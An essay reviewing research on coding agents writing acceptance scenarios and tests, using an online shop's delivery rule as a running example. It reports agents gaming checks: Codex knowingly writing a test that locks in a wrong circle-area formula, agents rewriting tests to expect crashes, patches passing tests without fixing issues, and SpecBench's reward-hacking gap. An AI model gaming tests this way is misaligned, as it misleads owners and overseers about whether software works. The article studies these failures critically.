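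Deciding how the software should behave takes as long as it did before coding agents. An agent can point out that nobody has said whether the $50 threshold for free delivery applies before or after a voucher, but the answer depends on how much the shop's owner is willing to spend on free delivery. Only the owner can decide that, and may need to look at the accounts first.

When scenarios are easy to update, it is also easier to hide a bug by changing one. Suppose the $60 scenario fails after a change. The owner may have raised the threshold to $75, leaving the scenario out of date, or somebody may have broken the delivery code. A programmer who has to repair the scenario by hand has a reason to find out which. An agent can change the expected charge from $0 to $5 in seconds, and the suite will pass in either case. *TDD inside the agent loop* acknowledges that agents can fix failing tests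 "the wrong way around".

The article describes its writer's ongoing trial of Approved Scenarios, a method promoted by software developer Ivett Ördög. Each application gets its own small program that displays scenarios in a form people can easily judge. Once someone has checked a result thoroughly, they freeze it. If a later change produces a different result, a person has to approve the new one. At the shop, the owner would see that a $60 order now costs $5 to deliver, and would accept or reject the change. The owner spends time on this only when an expected result changes, but has to read each change before approving it for the method to protect the shop.

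## Can the agent write the scenarios itself?

A coding agent can draft a Given-When-Then scenario in seconds. How far to trust the draft depends on whether the agent was writing down a known intent or had to find out what the intent was. If the shop's owner has said that customers who pay $50 or more for the goods get free delivery, writing the $60 scenario is mostly a matter of clear wording. But nobody at the shop knew whether the $50 applied before or after a voucher until the developer asked and the owner decided.

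BDD separates discovery, which is working out what the software should do, from formulation, which is wording the scenarios. Its conversations were for discovery. A model can take over formulation, which the developer and tester would otherwise do after the meeting. But when it writes scenarios from a one-line request, it also does the discovery by guessing, and the resulting Gherkin looks the same as Gherkin based on the owner's answers.

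### Drafting scenarios from a written source

Laws are a good test of formulation because the rules are already written down. In *From Law to Gherkin*, Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each to turn the same 30 food-safety provisions into Gherkin. Ten software students at the University of Ottawa, from senior undergraduates to final-year doctoral students, rated the 60 specifications on five-point scales, with two students rating each one.

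The ratings were very high. On every measure, more than 90 percent fell in the top two grades:

- 95 percent for relevance to the provision
- 94 percent for completeness
- 100 percent for clarity
- 93 percent for keeping each scenario to a single purpose
- 92 percent for time saved compared with writing from scratch

The two models did about equally well. The students' written comments were less favorable, and 64 of the 105 pointed out possible problems. Twenty-five concerned missing requirements, clauses or variants, 16 concerned content that was not in the law, and 14 concerned scenarios that mixed several purposes.

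One provision requires inspectors to determine the net quantity of a packaged liquid as if it were at 20°C. A sensible program would measure the liquid at its current temperature and calculate its volume at 20°C. The model's scenarios instead required the liquid to be at 20°C. If it wasn't, the system had to display a warning and refuse to record the measurement. Both students who reviewed this specification objected. The Gherkin was well formed, though, and a programmer could easily have automated it.

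Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the most dangerous of these errors. A reviewer can spot an invented warning message by reading the scenario, but has to go back to the law to notice a missing clause. A program that ignores the missing clause can still pass every test. The student raters were not lawyers or food inspectors, and the researchers had no set of correct scenarios to compare with, so the raters may have missed some omissions too. The high completeness scores mainly show that the drafts looked complete to programmers.

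Rathnayake and colleagues collected 500 user stories, with fuller descriptions and human-written scenarios, from four products of one company. Three models, all old by now, drafted new scenarios. For each model, a different pair of senior testers, each with more than ten years' experience, rated 200 drafts on a five-point scale. Claude 3 Opus averaged 4.06, GPT-4o 3.79 and Gemini 1.5 Flash 3.39, though some of the difference may come from the testers.

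The prompts asked for one scenario per story, covering the most important case in which nothing goes wrong. This tested the models' wording, not whether they would have thought of a basket of exactly $50 or a voucher.

The quality of the models' scenarios depended more on the description than on the user story. When the models received the description without the user story, quality fell by 2 to 6 percent. When they received only the user story, it fell by 19 to 28 percent. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, did the scoring in this part of the study, and its scores are not fully reliable. With the same prompt, it gave GPT-4o's scenarios an average of 3.55 for a sample of 200 stories and 4.63 for all 500. Since the 200 were among the 500, the other 300 would need an average above 5, which is impossible on a five-point scale. However, all three models did worse with only the user story, as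 one would expect, because a user story deliberately leaves out the details.

In an example from the paper, somebody had settled those details before any model started to write. The original ticket is a request for expiry dates on shared files. In the comments, one team member asks about time zones and another answers, "Yes, UTC". The researchers removed comments when they prepared the data, but the cleaned description includes UTC. It also specifies that the system sends a notification 24 hours before expiry, where the ticket had only "before".

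Rathnayake and colleagues advise teams that want to generate scenarios to write fuller descriptions that include acceptance criteria and unusual cases. A programmer would learn these details in conversation, but a model needs them in writing. The researchers also warn that teams could let models replace these conversations altogether, and then nobody would have the details to write down.

### How well do agents' tests catch faults?

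Mutation testing measures tests more objectively than ratings measure scenarios. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) used it on 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust. The researchers deleted the projects' own tests and had three coding agents write new ones. Then they made up to 120 small changes to each program, such as swapping a plus for a minus or reversing a condition, and ran both the old and new tests against each change. The table shows the average mutation score, which is the share of these changes that the tests caught.

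| Who wrote the tests | All projects | Small (under 1,000 lines) | Large (5,000 to 10,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 82% | 86% | 75% |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 78% | 85% | 65% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 84% | 55% |
| The projects' developers | 63% | 67% | 57% |

All three agents beat the developers on average. Their lead shrank as the projects grew, and on large ones Codex did no better than the developers. Even the large ones are small compared with most commercial software, and companies may test their programs more thoroughly than volunteers do. Some of the agents' advantage also came from the number of tests they wrote. Claude Code wrote about 300 tests per project, and 13.5 percent of them still passed after the researchers replaced every function body with code that does nothing. Codex wrote about 47 tests per project, and 8 percent of them still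 passed.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, sets a stricter standard. In 90 of its tasks, an agent has to write tests for a particular behavior in a real program. The tests must pass on the working program and fail when the relevant code is made to do nothing. They must also cover every essential case on a checklist written by experienced engineers, as judged by a language model. GPT-5.4 in Codex did best, succeeding on 44 percent of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better, since each successive version of Claude Opus scored higher on a sample of these tasks.

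The agents usually failed by checking too little. In one task, the function under test processes incoming mail according to a rule. GPT-5.4 wrote a test with two messages that the program had already seen, and checked that the function returned 0, made no calls to the mail server and left both messages in place. A function that does nothing would pass this test. The engineers' reference solution used messages that the program had to mark as read, move or delete, so broken code gave a different result. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents often tested what a function should do and rarely tested what it should not do or what should stay the same.

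The shop's $60 scenario has the same weakness on its own. It expects a delivery charge of $0, so a program that never charges for delivery would pass it. Only the $40 scenario shows that the program can charge for delivery.

### What a mutation score can't show

Both studies assume the existing program is correct. Each planted fault changes the code's current behavior, and a test catches the fault by detecting that change. If the code is already wrong, a good score means the tests enforce the wrong behavior.

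Pasternak and colleagues found an agent doing this knowingly. One of the projects, a geometry library, calculates the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex noted the mistake while planning its tests, then wrote a test that requires an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, although the true area is 4π. Its instructions were to leave the program alone and finish with a passing test suite, and a correct test would have failed. Its test will fail if anyone changes the formula, even to correct it.

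In another project, the agent expected an error message when the inputs were missing, and the program contained code to produce it. But the program crashed for a different reason, so the agent changed its test to expect the crash. The researchers found similar mistakes in 75 of 675 Codex runs, or 11 percent. They then told the agent to work out each expected result from a stated rule or an independent calculation, to read all the source files first, and to measure which lines its tests ran. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70 to 74 percent. That may well be a real improvement, but the mutation score doesn't measure whether the agent wrote fewer tests that preserve errors.

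These tests were written after the code. In ATDD the scenario is written first, so the agent has no existing mistake to copy, but it can still make one of its own.

### When the scenario and the code share a mistake

Suppose the shop's owner skips the meeting and types, "Free delivery when the customer pays $50 or more. Add vouchers too." The agent takes "pays $50" to mean the price of the basket before the voucher, and writes this scenario:

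```
Scenario: A voucher on a large order
  Given a basket of goods worth $60
  And a voucher for $15
  When the customer checks out
  Then the customer pays $45 for the goods
  And the delivery charge is $0
```

The agent runs the scenario, sees it fail, and writes code that calculates delivery from the original $60. The scenario then passes, along with all the earlier ones, but under the owner's rule this customer owes $5 for delivery.

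The team's own voucher scenario did not check the delivery charge, but this one is worse because it requires the wrong charge. If a programmer later corrects the code, the scenario will fail, and an agent told to keep the suite passing may put the mistake back.

Mutation testing would not expose the agent's misreading. A mutation might correct the program by calculating delivery from the reduced price instead of the original one. The agent's scenario would then fail, and the tool would count this as a caught fault, so the misreading would raise the mutation score.

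The same thing can happen to a human programmer who writes both the tests and the code. Extreme Programming guarded against it by having the customer define the acceptance tests, so that a misreading by the programmers would show up as a failing test. That protection disappears when one model writes both the tests and the code. Pasternak and colleagues cite a controlled study in which generated tests inherited mistakes from code the same model had written.

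Giving the two jobs to separate agents helps only if the agents misread different things. Suppose a model misreads the delivery sentence one time in ten, always in the same way. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Who writes the scenario and the code | Both wrong, so everything passes | One wrong, so the scenario fails |
|---|---|---|
| One agent in one session | 10 in 100 | 0 in 100 |
| Two agents whose mistakes are unrelated | 1 in 100 | 18 in 100 |
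| Two agents, where one repeats the other's mistake nine times in ten | 9 in 100 | 2 in 100 |

A failing scenario is the useful outcome, because somebody then has to find out whether the scenario or the code is wrong. Two sessions of the same model are probably closer to the last row than to the middle one, since they will tend to interpret the same sentence the same way. Models from different companies may differ more, but they were trained on much the same text. Robert C. Martin's workflow, in which one agent writes the Gherkin and another the code, has this limit too.

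### Checking against a program that already works

One solution is to check the agents' work against something that no model wrote. Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid, did this in an experiment in August 2026. The main result in *What it Takes for Coding Agents to Complete Large Software Tasks* (Luan, 2026) is that agents did far better when the same model first wrote a standard for the finished work.

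The tasks came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which an agent rebuilds an existing program. The agent can run the original freely but can't see its source code, and its version is scored by hidden tests. Factory chose 24 of the hardest tasks and tried each in two ways. In the first, a single agent wrote the program, checked its own work and decided when to stop. In the second, a validator agent explored the original program before any coding and built a large set of test cases from it. An implementer agent then wrote the new program without seeing those cases. A third agent described the failures to the implementer in general terms and decided when the program was ready. All three roles used the same model, with a few substitutions.

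| Model | Median score, single agent | Median score, three roles |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 56.7 | 89.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 45.1 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6 | 66.2 |

The largest gains came where the single agent had stopped early. One agent asked to rebuild GDAL, a program for processing maps and satellite images, wrote 17,000 lines, reproduced 36 percent of the behavior and declared the work finished. The three-role version grew to 115,000 lines and reached 90 percent. Luan explains that an agent that makes up its checks as it goes can confirm only what it thought to build. A list written in advance shows what is still missing.

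Factory has a commercial interest in this result, because it is building the method into its product and invites readers to join a waiting list. It also ran each combination only once. The three-role version of GDAL used 14 times as many credits and 13 times as much time. Luan argues that the extra spending doesn't explain the result, since every agent working alone stopped by its own choice. But no run sent a lone agent back to work with the same budget, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the written standard from the effect of being told to continue. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the log viewer lnav scored lower with the method, at 20.6 instead of 43.5.

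Even at face value, the result supports a narrower claim than the headline suggests. The validator was good at making a long list of behaviors to check, but it never had to decide what any of them should be, because the original program supplied the expected answers. For GDAL, each test case ran the original and the copy with the same input and compared their output byte by byte. If the validator had misunderstood an option, the original would still have given the right result.

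The shop would be in this position if it were replacing an old checkout program. An agent could enter a $60 basket and a $15 voucher into the old program and see that it charges $5 for delivery. For a new shop, only the owner can supply that figure. Luan acknowledges that a new product would need a different source for its standard, such as designs that users have approved.

### Proposing examples for a person to judge

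The owner can supply the answers without writing the scenarios, by accepting or rejecting examples that a model proposes. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this, called TiCoder. A programmer describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and tests. The tool shows the programmer a test and asks whether it matches what they meant. It discards programs that conflict with the answer, then repeats the process.

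In a study of TiCoder with 15 programmers, they judged the correctness of AI-written code better with the tool and reported less mental effort. A larger trial used four models and a simulated user. After at most five questions, the share of problems where the model's first choice of program was correct rose by an average of about 46 percentage points. The simulated user always knew the right answer, but the shop's owner may not know it.

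The tool may need only a few questions when there are few possible answers. The $40 and $60 scenarios left 20 possible whole-dollar thresholds for free delivery. If the tool asks about a $50 basket, the owner's answer removes half of them. Five such questions are always enough to find the right threshold, and the owner doesn't have to read any code.

The form of the question probably also matters, since a busy owner may approve the agent's finished voucher scenario without noticing the wrong "$0" on its last line. The case is harder to overlook when the agent presents it as a choice: "A customer buys $60 of goods and uses a $15 voucher. Is delivery free, or $5?" The tester and developer did something similar with their index cards, except that here a model comes up with the case.

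Whether this case comes up depends on the model's candidate programs. If some calculate delivery before the voucher and others after it, they produce different results for this basket, which gives the tool a good reason to ask about it. If the model interprets the sentence the same way every time, all the programs charge $0 and no test can distinguish them, so there is no particular reason for the tool to choose this basket. The owner would then have to bring up vouchers and delivery without being asked.

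## Do tests first and small slices improve what agents build?

ATDD and BDD combine three habits: having tests to run, writing them before the code, and building one small slice at a time. Researchers can switch each habit on or off in a coding agent by changing the instructions or the software around the model, then repeat the same tasks.

### Web applications in a test loop

Liang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications*, ran an experiment close to ATDD. They picked 20 web applications at random from WebGen-Bench, a set of 101 tasks. Each task has a written description and human-written tests, about six per application across the full set. Each test describes what a user does and what should then appear on the page.

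An agent can't judge a web page from error messages alone, so a tool called TDDev runs the tests in a browser. A language model reads a text description of the page's buttons, fields and labels, writes the next action for Playwright, and repeats this until it returns a verdict of pass, partial or fail. After a failure, TDDev sends the coding agent a short report of the steps it took and what it found, such as a login form with no submit button.

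The agents worked under four conditions:

- **No test loop.** The agent reads the description and the tests, builds the application and stops.
- **One feature at a time.** The agent builds and repairs the feature behind one test before it starts the next.
- **Whole project.** The agent builds everything. TDDev then runs all the tests and sends back the failures, for up to five rounds.
- **Agent decides.** The agent gets the testing tools and instructions for test-driven work, and chooses when to use them.

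The agents without a loop could also read the tests, so the experiment measures what agents gain from running tests and repairing failures, not from reading the tests.

In simplified form, the procedure for one feature at a time looks like this:

```python
regression_suite = []
for test in acceptance_tests:
    agent.build_feature(test)
    for attempt in range(5):
        site = deploy(application)
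        results = run(regression_suite + [test], site)
        if results.none_failed():
            regression_suite.append(test)
            break
        agent.repair(results.failures())
```

At the shop, the agent would build delivery for the $40 basket, then the $60 basket, then the voucher. While it worked on the voucher, all three tests would run after every attempt. If the voucher code crashed checkouts without a voucher, the two delivery tests would fail and the agent would have to fix the code before moving on. However, a feature can be admitted with only a partial pass, and after five failed attempts the procedure moves on and leaves the failing test out of the regression suite.

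Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each finished application once against the human-written tests, with half credit for a partial pass. The table shows the average scores in percent. OpenCode is a full-featured open-source coding agent. The other rows are for a minimal agent that could only read files, write files and run commands.

| Model that built the application | No test loop | One feature at a time | Whole project | Agent decides |
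|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8 | 84.6 | 83.2 | 91.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 87.3 |
| MiniMax M3 in OpenCode | 72.0 | 89.2 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.5, tested by itself | 75.0 | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5, tested by Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 84.4 |

Sonnet gained 15.5 to 23.7 points from a loop, and MiniMax gained about 16 to 22. When Qwen3.5 both wrote the code and ran the tests, it gained little or did worse. It would see a button in the page description, write a command that pointed to nothing, and attribute the failure to the application. In one case, the same mistake used up all five rounds. More than half of its test runs ended in a failure verdict, and the agent abandoned 49 percent of the features. When Sonnet ran the tests and Qwen3.5 still wrote the code, the share of abandoned features fell to 12 percent and all three loops helped, but only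 the gain in the last column was statistically significant.

Liang and colleagues conclude that a loop is only as good as its feedback. They also checked the testing tool on ten tiny applications, each in a working version and a version with one planted fault. The tool caught the fault in all 20 tests of the broken versions, but it wrongly reported a failure in 5 of the 20 tests of the working ones. In one case, the test step was to click the "add" button, but the calculator's button was labeled "+". Such false failures waste repair rounds but don't hide faults. The trial covered only ten easy faults, and a tool that missed one fault in ten would still have about a 35 percent chance of catching all ten.

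The loops used a lot of computation. With Sonnet, the whole-project loop added 1.5 million tokens per application, the agent that decided for itself added 4 million, and building one feature at a time added 4.3 million. About 96 percent of the tokens in the study were input, mostly context the model reread. The whole-project loop gave the most improvement per token in four of the five rows.

### What the TDDev scores leave open

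The final scores came from the same human-written tests the agents had worked toward, so the gains show that a loop helps an agent meet targets it can see. An application would lose no points for getting the delivery charge wrong after a voucher was applied, unless a test checked that charge.

Sonnet was also the final judge. In the first and last rows of the table, it had already judged the application during the work, and the agent had made repairs to satisfy those judgments. This may explain some of the recovery in the last row.

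The sample is small, so the order of the models without a loop means little. Qwen3.5 did best in that condition, with a score of 75.0, although it has the lowest coding score of the three models on an outside index. The 95 percent confidence interval for its 75.0 runs from about 65 to 85. Liang and colleagues tested whether each loop differed significantly from the condition without one, but didn't test the loops against each other.

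TDDev can also draft acceptance tests from a description, although the main experiment didn't use this feature. Its drafts covered 89 percent of the 647 human-written tests in WebGen-Bench. The tests it missed often concerned details the description didn't specify, such as a confirmation message or the order of a list, which a product owner would normally supply.

In a separate trial, three professional developers each built an application with and without TDDev. Without it, sessions averaged 15.2 minutes, including 4.7 minutes spent testing the result and writing corrections. With it, sessions averaged 18.7 minutes, but the developers spent no time on testing or corrections after setup. During setup they had revised the proposed tests, which is the part of ATDD that needs a person's judgment.

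### Tests from people and tests from the agent

Most other studies use SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, an agent submits a patch, or set of code changes, and hidden tests check whether the patch resolves the issue and whether older features still work.

*TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala and colleagues, 2025) gave agents those hidden tests. One agent proposes a patch, others each investigate a single failing test and report the cause, and the first then tries again. None of them may edit the tests. With the human-written tests, the system solved 94.3 percent of the issues it could run. When a model had to write the tests from the issue, the system solved 68.0 percent and cost four times as much per issue.

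The 94.3 percent is a score on visible tests, as in TDDev. Three engineers checked 800 runs from this benchmark and a smaller one for cheating. They found seven patches that passed the tests without solving the problem, which the researchers counted as failures.

How a system uses test results evidently matters a great deal. On the smaller benchmark, Han and colleagues gave the same tests to TDFlow and four other systems, all using GPT-4.1. TDFlow solved 88.8 percent of the issues, one of the other systems solved 61 percent, and the remaining three solved just under half.

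The researchers concluded that writing good tests is now the main obstacle, because TDFlow solved 93.3 percent of the issues for which every test the model wrote was valid, meaning that it failed on the old code and passed on the official fix. But a model probably writes valid tests most often for issues that are clear and easy to fix, so better tests on the harder issues might not lead to the same success rate.

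Valid tests are also rare. *REAgent* (2026), which describes a system that works from structured requirements, used a similar definition and found that between 23 and 46 percent of the system's tests were correct, compared with 13 percent when a model wrote tests without that guidance. The paper still reports that imperfect tests can substantially improve results.

A larger study found no such benefit. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4 percent of the issues and wrote new test files on 84 percent. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8 percent and wrote them on 2 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4 percent and wrote them on almost every issue.

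Those figures can't show what the tests contributed, because the models also differ in skill. The researchers therefore changed the prompts for four models to either request or discourage new test files. The models often complied, but the number of solved issues changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Computing effort changed substantially for three of the models. The result doesn't rule out a gain of one or two percentage points, and it applies only to new test files, since every agent could still run the project's existing tests.

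The effect may be small partly because of what agents put in their tests. In the study's test files, statements that printed values outnumbered assertions, the lines that can make a test fail. The agents were often using tests to see what the program did, which can help them find a bug but won't make a test fail when the fix is wrong.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 189 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. When it also had to review its own patch as a hostile reviewer, it solved 184 and took more than four times as many steps. About four in five reviews led to no changes.

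The researchers then trained the model to write better tests, using 230 of the issues and keeping the other 270 for evaluation. The model first learned from examples of useful runs. It then wrote a patch and a test for each issue, and software planted faults in the patch. The model earned a reward for a correct patch and for a test that failed on the faulty versions. The researchers used the hidden tests to confirm which versions were wrong, so in training a bad test could not look good just because the patch and the test shared the same misreading of the issue.

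The model's typical test had no assertions before the second stage and 11 after it. Its tests accepted 13 percent of wrong patches, down from 30 percent for the untrained model. The model solved 31.9 percent of the 270 evaluation issues at the first attempt before training, 35.2 percent after the first stage, and 43.0 percent after the second.

Some of that gain came from better patches. To isolate the effect of the tests, Mohsin and colleagues had the untrained model write the patches and the trained model write the tests that decided which patch to submit. This raised the share of issues resolved from 31.9 to 36.5 percent, about 12 more out of 270. The modest gain on this one benchmark came from changing only which model wrote the tests.

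Tests from people who know the right answer therefore help agents most, at least on the behavior those tests cover. An agent's own tests are much less dependable. Asking for more of them had no measurable effect in Chen and colleagues' study, but training a model to write tests that reject wrong code did help.

### Does it matter that the tests come first?

*TDD inside the agent loop* reports a small experiment in which agents told to follow TDD usually produced lower-ranked programs than agents that weren't. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) also found no benefit from the instruction and suspected that it did harm. They gave 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified to a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder-30B running on consumer hardware. One group of runs used an ordinary prompt, a second added instructions to write tests first, and a third added both those instructions and a map of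 which existing tests exercise which files.

| | Ordinary prompt | Tests first | Tests first, with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Working tests that the patches broke | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Share of working tests broken | 6.1% | 9.9% | 1.8% |

Alonso and colleagues conclude that agents need to know which tests to check, and that procedural instructions can be worse than none. They suggest that a small model makes better use of a few specific facts than of a long procedure.

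The totals depend heavily on a few issues, because one bad patch can break hundreds of tests. The test-first agent broke 799 tests, but 251 of those came from two issues for which the agent with the ordinary prompt submitted no patch. Without those two issues, the test-first agent broke 548, slightly fewer than the ordinary agent's 562. The map's advantage also comes mostly from two issues, which account for 402 of the tests that the ordinary agent broke. On one, the agent with the map broke 12 tests instead of 322, and on the other it submitted no patch. On the remaining issues, the ordinary agent broke 160 tests and the agent with the map broke 143.

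The number of issues solved is steadier, and writing tests first did not increase it. The results come from one small model, and a stronger one might follow the procedure better.

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Its first experiment compared several ways of prompting a model to reason before it answers, using three models and 224 short programming problems. A prompt that had the model write tests before its solution did best with all three. When the researchers removed only the request for tests, scores fell from 70.0 to 68.4 percent with GPT-5-mini, from 67.9 to 67.3 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 44.9 to 43.8 with a small Qwen model. One percentage point is about two problems. This comparison is between writing tests first and writing none, so it can't show whether writing them afterwards would have helped as much.

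In their second, more demanding experiment, the agent had to fill in 455 missing functions in eight real Python projects. The projects' own tests, which the agent could not see or run, decided the score. The agent wrote its own tests first, then the function, and ran the tests. After each run, it could revise the tests or the function, for up to ten rounds.

| | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
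|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, a widely used simple agent | 61.3% | 84.2% | 53.0% |
| TDD-Agent without tests or revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Three partial versions of TDD-Agent | 70–72% | 76–82% | 54–57% |
| Full TDD-Agent | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

One partial version wrote tests first but got only one round. Another kept revising the code but could never change its first tests. The third wrote no tests and only reread and revised its code. All three helped a little, but the full version did better than any of them. The agent never saw the tests used for scoring, so this is stronger evidence of working software than TDDev's scores on visible tests.

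Most of the improvement in the experiment came from revising the tests and the code together. An agent's first tests often contain mistakes, and if it has to keep them, it will write code that fits the mistakes. Han and colleagues give this as the main reason TDFlow did poorly with its own tests. Letting the agent revise the tests is safe only because they are its own guesses. If the shop's owner had approved a voucher scenario, an agent with the same freedom could change the owner's $45 to match its code.

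Most of the remaining failures in TDD-Agent were functions that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. The code matched the agent's tests, but both were incomplete, much like the voucher scenario that an agent wrote with free delivery built into it. Writing the tests first did not prevent this, because the same model interpreted the task for both the tests and the code.

Mohsin and colleagues also tried eight sets of instructions for Qwen3-Coder-30B, including one for TDD. The TDD set told the agent to write a failing test, confirm that it failed for the right reason, and write only the code needed to pass it. Another called for two to four Given-When-Then scenarios, including error cases. A third called for small increments with a check after each, and a fourth combined these increments with TDD. Three others called for finding the root cause, writing defensive code, and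 exploring broadly before any change. The last named no particular method.

Together, the eight versions solved 305 of the 500 issues, counting an issue as solved if any version succeeded. A control that took eight attempts without the different instructions solved 234, so different ways of working evidently solve different issues. The researchers report only the combined figure, which is not evidence that TDD or scenarios did better than the plain instructions. That figure also relies on hidden tests to identify the successful attempt, which a team with a new program would not have.

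Another part of the study better supports one step of TDD, watching the test fail. The agent tried up to eight combinations of places to edit and ways to repair the fault. For each patch, software ran the agent's test twice, with the patch and without it. A test that passed both times earned no credit, because it could not detect the fault. This search solved 264 issues in about half as many steps as the eight-attempt control, which solved 234. When the researchers left out the run without the patch, the search solved 237.

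The same check would catch the shop's Then step with the forgotten `assert`, since that step passes whatever the program does. The agent doesn't have to write the test first, because software can remove a finished patch and rerun the test. The check works best on bug fixes. Removing an entirely new feature makes almost any test of it fail, so even a test that checks very little will look useful. For a new feature, the team would need to replace the code with something plausible but wrong, as mutation testing does.

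So seeing a test fail measurably helps agents, but the benefit of writing the test first is small or uncertain. Writing a scenario early can also show a human team that a rule is undecided, but in these experiments nobody was available to decide one.

### Does one slice at a time help?

TDDev allows a comparison between building one feature at a time and building everything first and then repairing it. The table shows the difference in final score and the tokens each loop added per application.

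| Model that built the application | Advantage of one feature at a time | Extra tokens, one feature at a time | Extra tokens, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.4 points | 4.3 million | 1.5 million |
| MiniMax M3 | 5.7 points | 7.5 million | 2.5 million |
| MiniMax M3 in OpenCode | 0.4 points | 5.9 million | 3.4 million |
| Qwen3.5, tested by itself | 9.2 points | 6.0 million | 1.9 million |
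| Qwen3.5, tested by Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 2.2 million | 1.2 million |

Building one feature at a time did better in every row but used about two to three times as many extra tokens. Some differences are tiny. If the 20 applications had the usual six tests each, a 1.4-point difference would be fewer than two tests. The five rows also use the same applications, so they aren't independent trials.

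The comparison varies the number of attempts as well as the size of the step. An agent working on one feature at a time gets up to five attempts per feature, which could mean about 30 for an application with six tests, while an agent working on the whole project gets five in total. A fairer test would give both the same number of attempts or tokens.

But more attempts might not have closed the gap. During the whole-project loop, Sonnet's score rose quickly over the first three rounds and then leveled off. MiniMax's average peaked in the third round and then fell slightly, and 14 of its 20 applications got worse at some point in the five rounds. While repairing one feature, the agent would change shared code, such as the navigation or a filter, and break another feature. The regression suite shows an agent that damage while it is still working on the feature that caused it.

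Tighter control didn't help every model. Sonnet scored 6.9 points higher when it decided for itself when to test than when it had to finish one feature at a time. MiniMax did about as well either way, and Qwen3.5, when judging its own work, did worse if it decided when to test. Liang and colleagues recommend having weaker models build one feature at a time and letting the strongest ones decide. Three models are a small sample for such a rule, but Anthropic's designer also dropped the sprints when a stronger model no longer needed them.

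Sonnet did better when no one else chose its steps. It could still have worked in small steps, so this result doesn't show that slices are useless. Sonnet ran the tests about seven times per application, fewer than MiniMax's 12, and scored higher.

The slices in TDDev also differ from those in ATDD because the agent received all the acceptance tests at the start, even when it built one feature at a time, and nobody changed a later test after seeing an earlier feature. The experiment could therefore measure whether slices keep an agent from breaking its own work, but not what an owner learns from seeing a finished slice. In the shop example, the agent would already have the test for the voucher before the owner saw the first delivery charge on the screen.

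## What happens when the agent can read the scenarios that judge it?

Suppose a coding agent has finished the online shop's checkout, and all three scenarios in the feature file pass. The agent's code looks like this:

```python
def check_out(self):
    if self.price >= 60:
        delivery = 0
    else:
        delivery = 5
    return Bill(goods=self.price - self.voucher,
                delivery=delivery)
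```

With the agent's code, the customer with the $40 basket pays $5 for delivery, the one with the $60 basket gets free delivery, and the one with the $15 voucher pays $45 for the goods, as the scenarios require. But the owner wanted free delivery from $50, counted after the voucher. The agent set the threshold at $60, the figure in the large-order scenario, and its code ignores the voucher when it sets the delivery charge. The right rule was in the same file, a few lines above the scenarios, but Cucumber doesn't run rules, so the test report would look the same whether or not the agent had followed it.

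These three scenarios are visible, meaning the agent could read them while it worked. Suppose the owner also has four held-out scenarios, which the agent never saw.

| Basket | Voucher | Customer pays for goods | Correct delivery charge | Program's charge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55 | none | $55 | free | $5 | fail |
| $30 | none | $30 | $5 | $5 | pass |
| $60 | $15 | $45 | $5 | free | fail |
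| $80 | $10 | $70 | free | free | pass |

The program passes every visible scenario and half of the held-out ones. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives a rough measure of how far the visible scenarios overstated its quality:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

The answer depends on which baskets the owner picks. If nobody had used a voucher, the program would have handled baskets of $20, $30, $80 and $90 correctly, and the gap would have been zero.

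### The same subtraction on large programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each check one feature. The researchers hold back a second set of tests that combine the same features. For example, when the task is to build a SQL database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test does all three in one query.

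The researchers tried to make the held-out tests fair. The specification tells the agent that people will use the features together, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The researchers reason that an agent that followed the specification would pass both, so they treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

The experiment covered about 2,000 runs, using GPT-5.2-Codex in Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and several other models in OpenCode. In each run, an outer program kept asking the agent to improve its work and decided which version to build on. Nearly all the agents got almost perfect visible scores, but their held-out scores were lower and varied much more. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points whichever outer program ran it. Weaker models generally had larger gaps than stronger ones, although their visible scores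 were about as good. A team that switched to a cheaper model could therefore get a worse program without any change in the test report.

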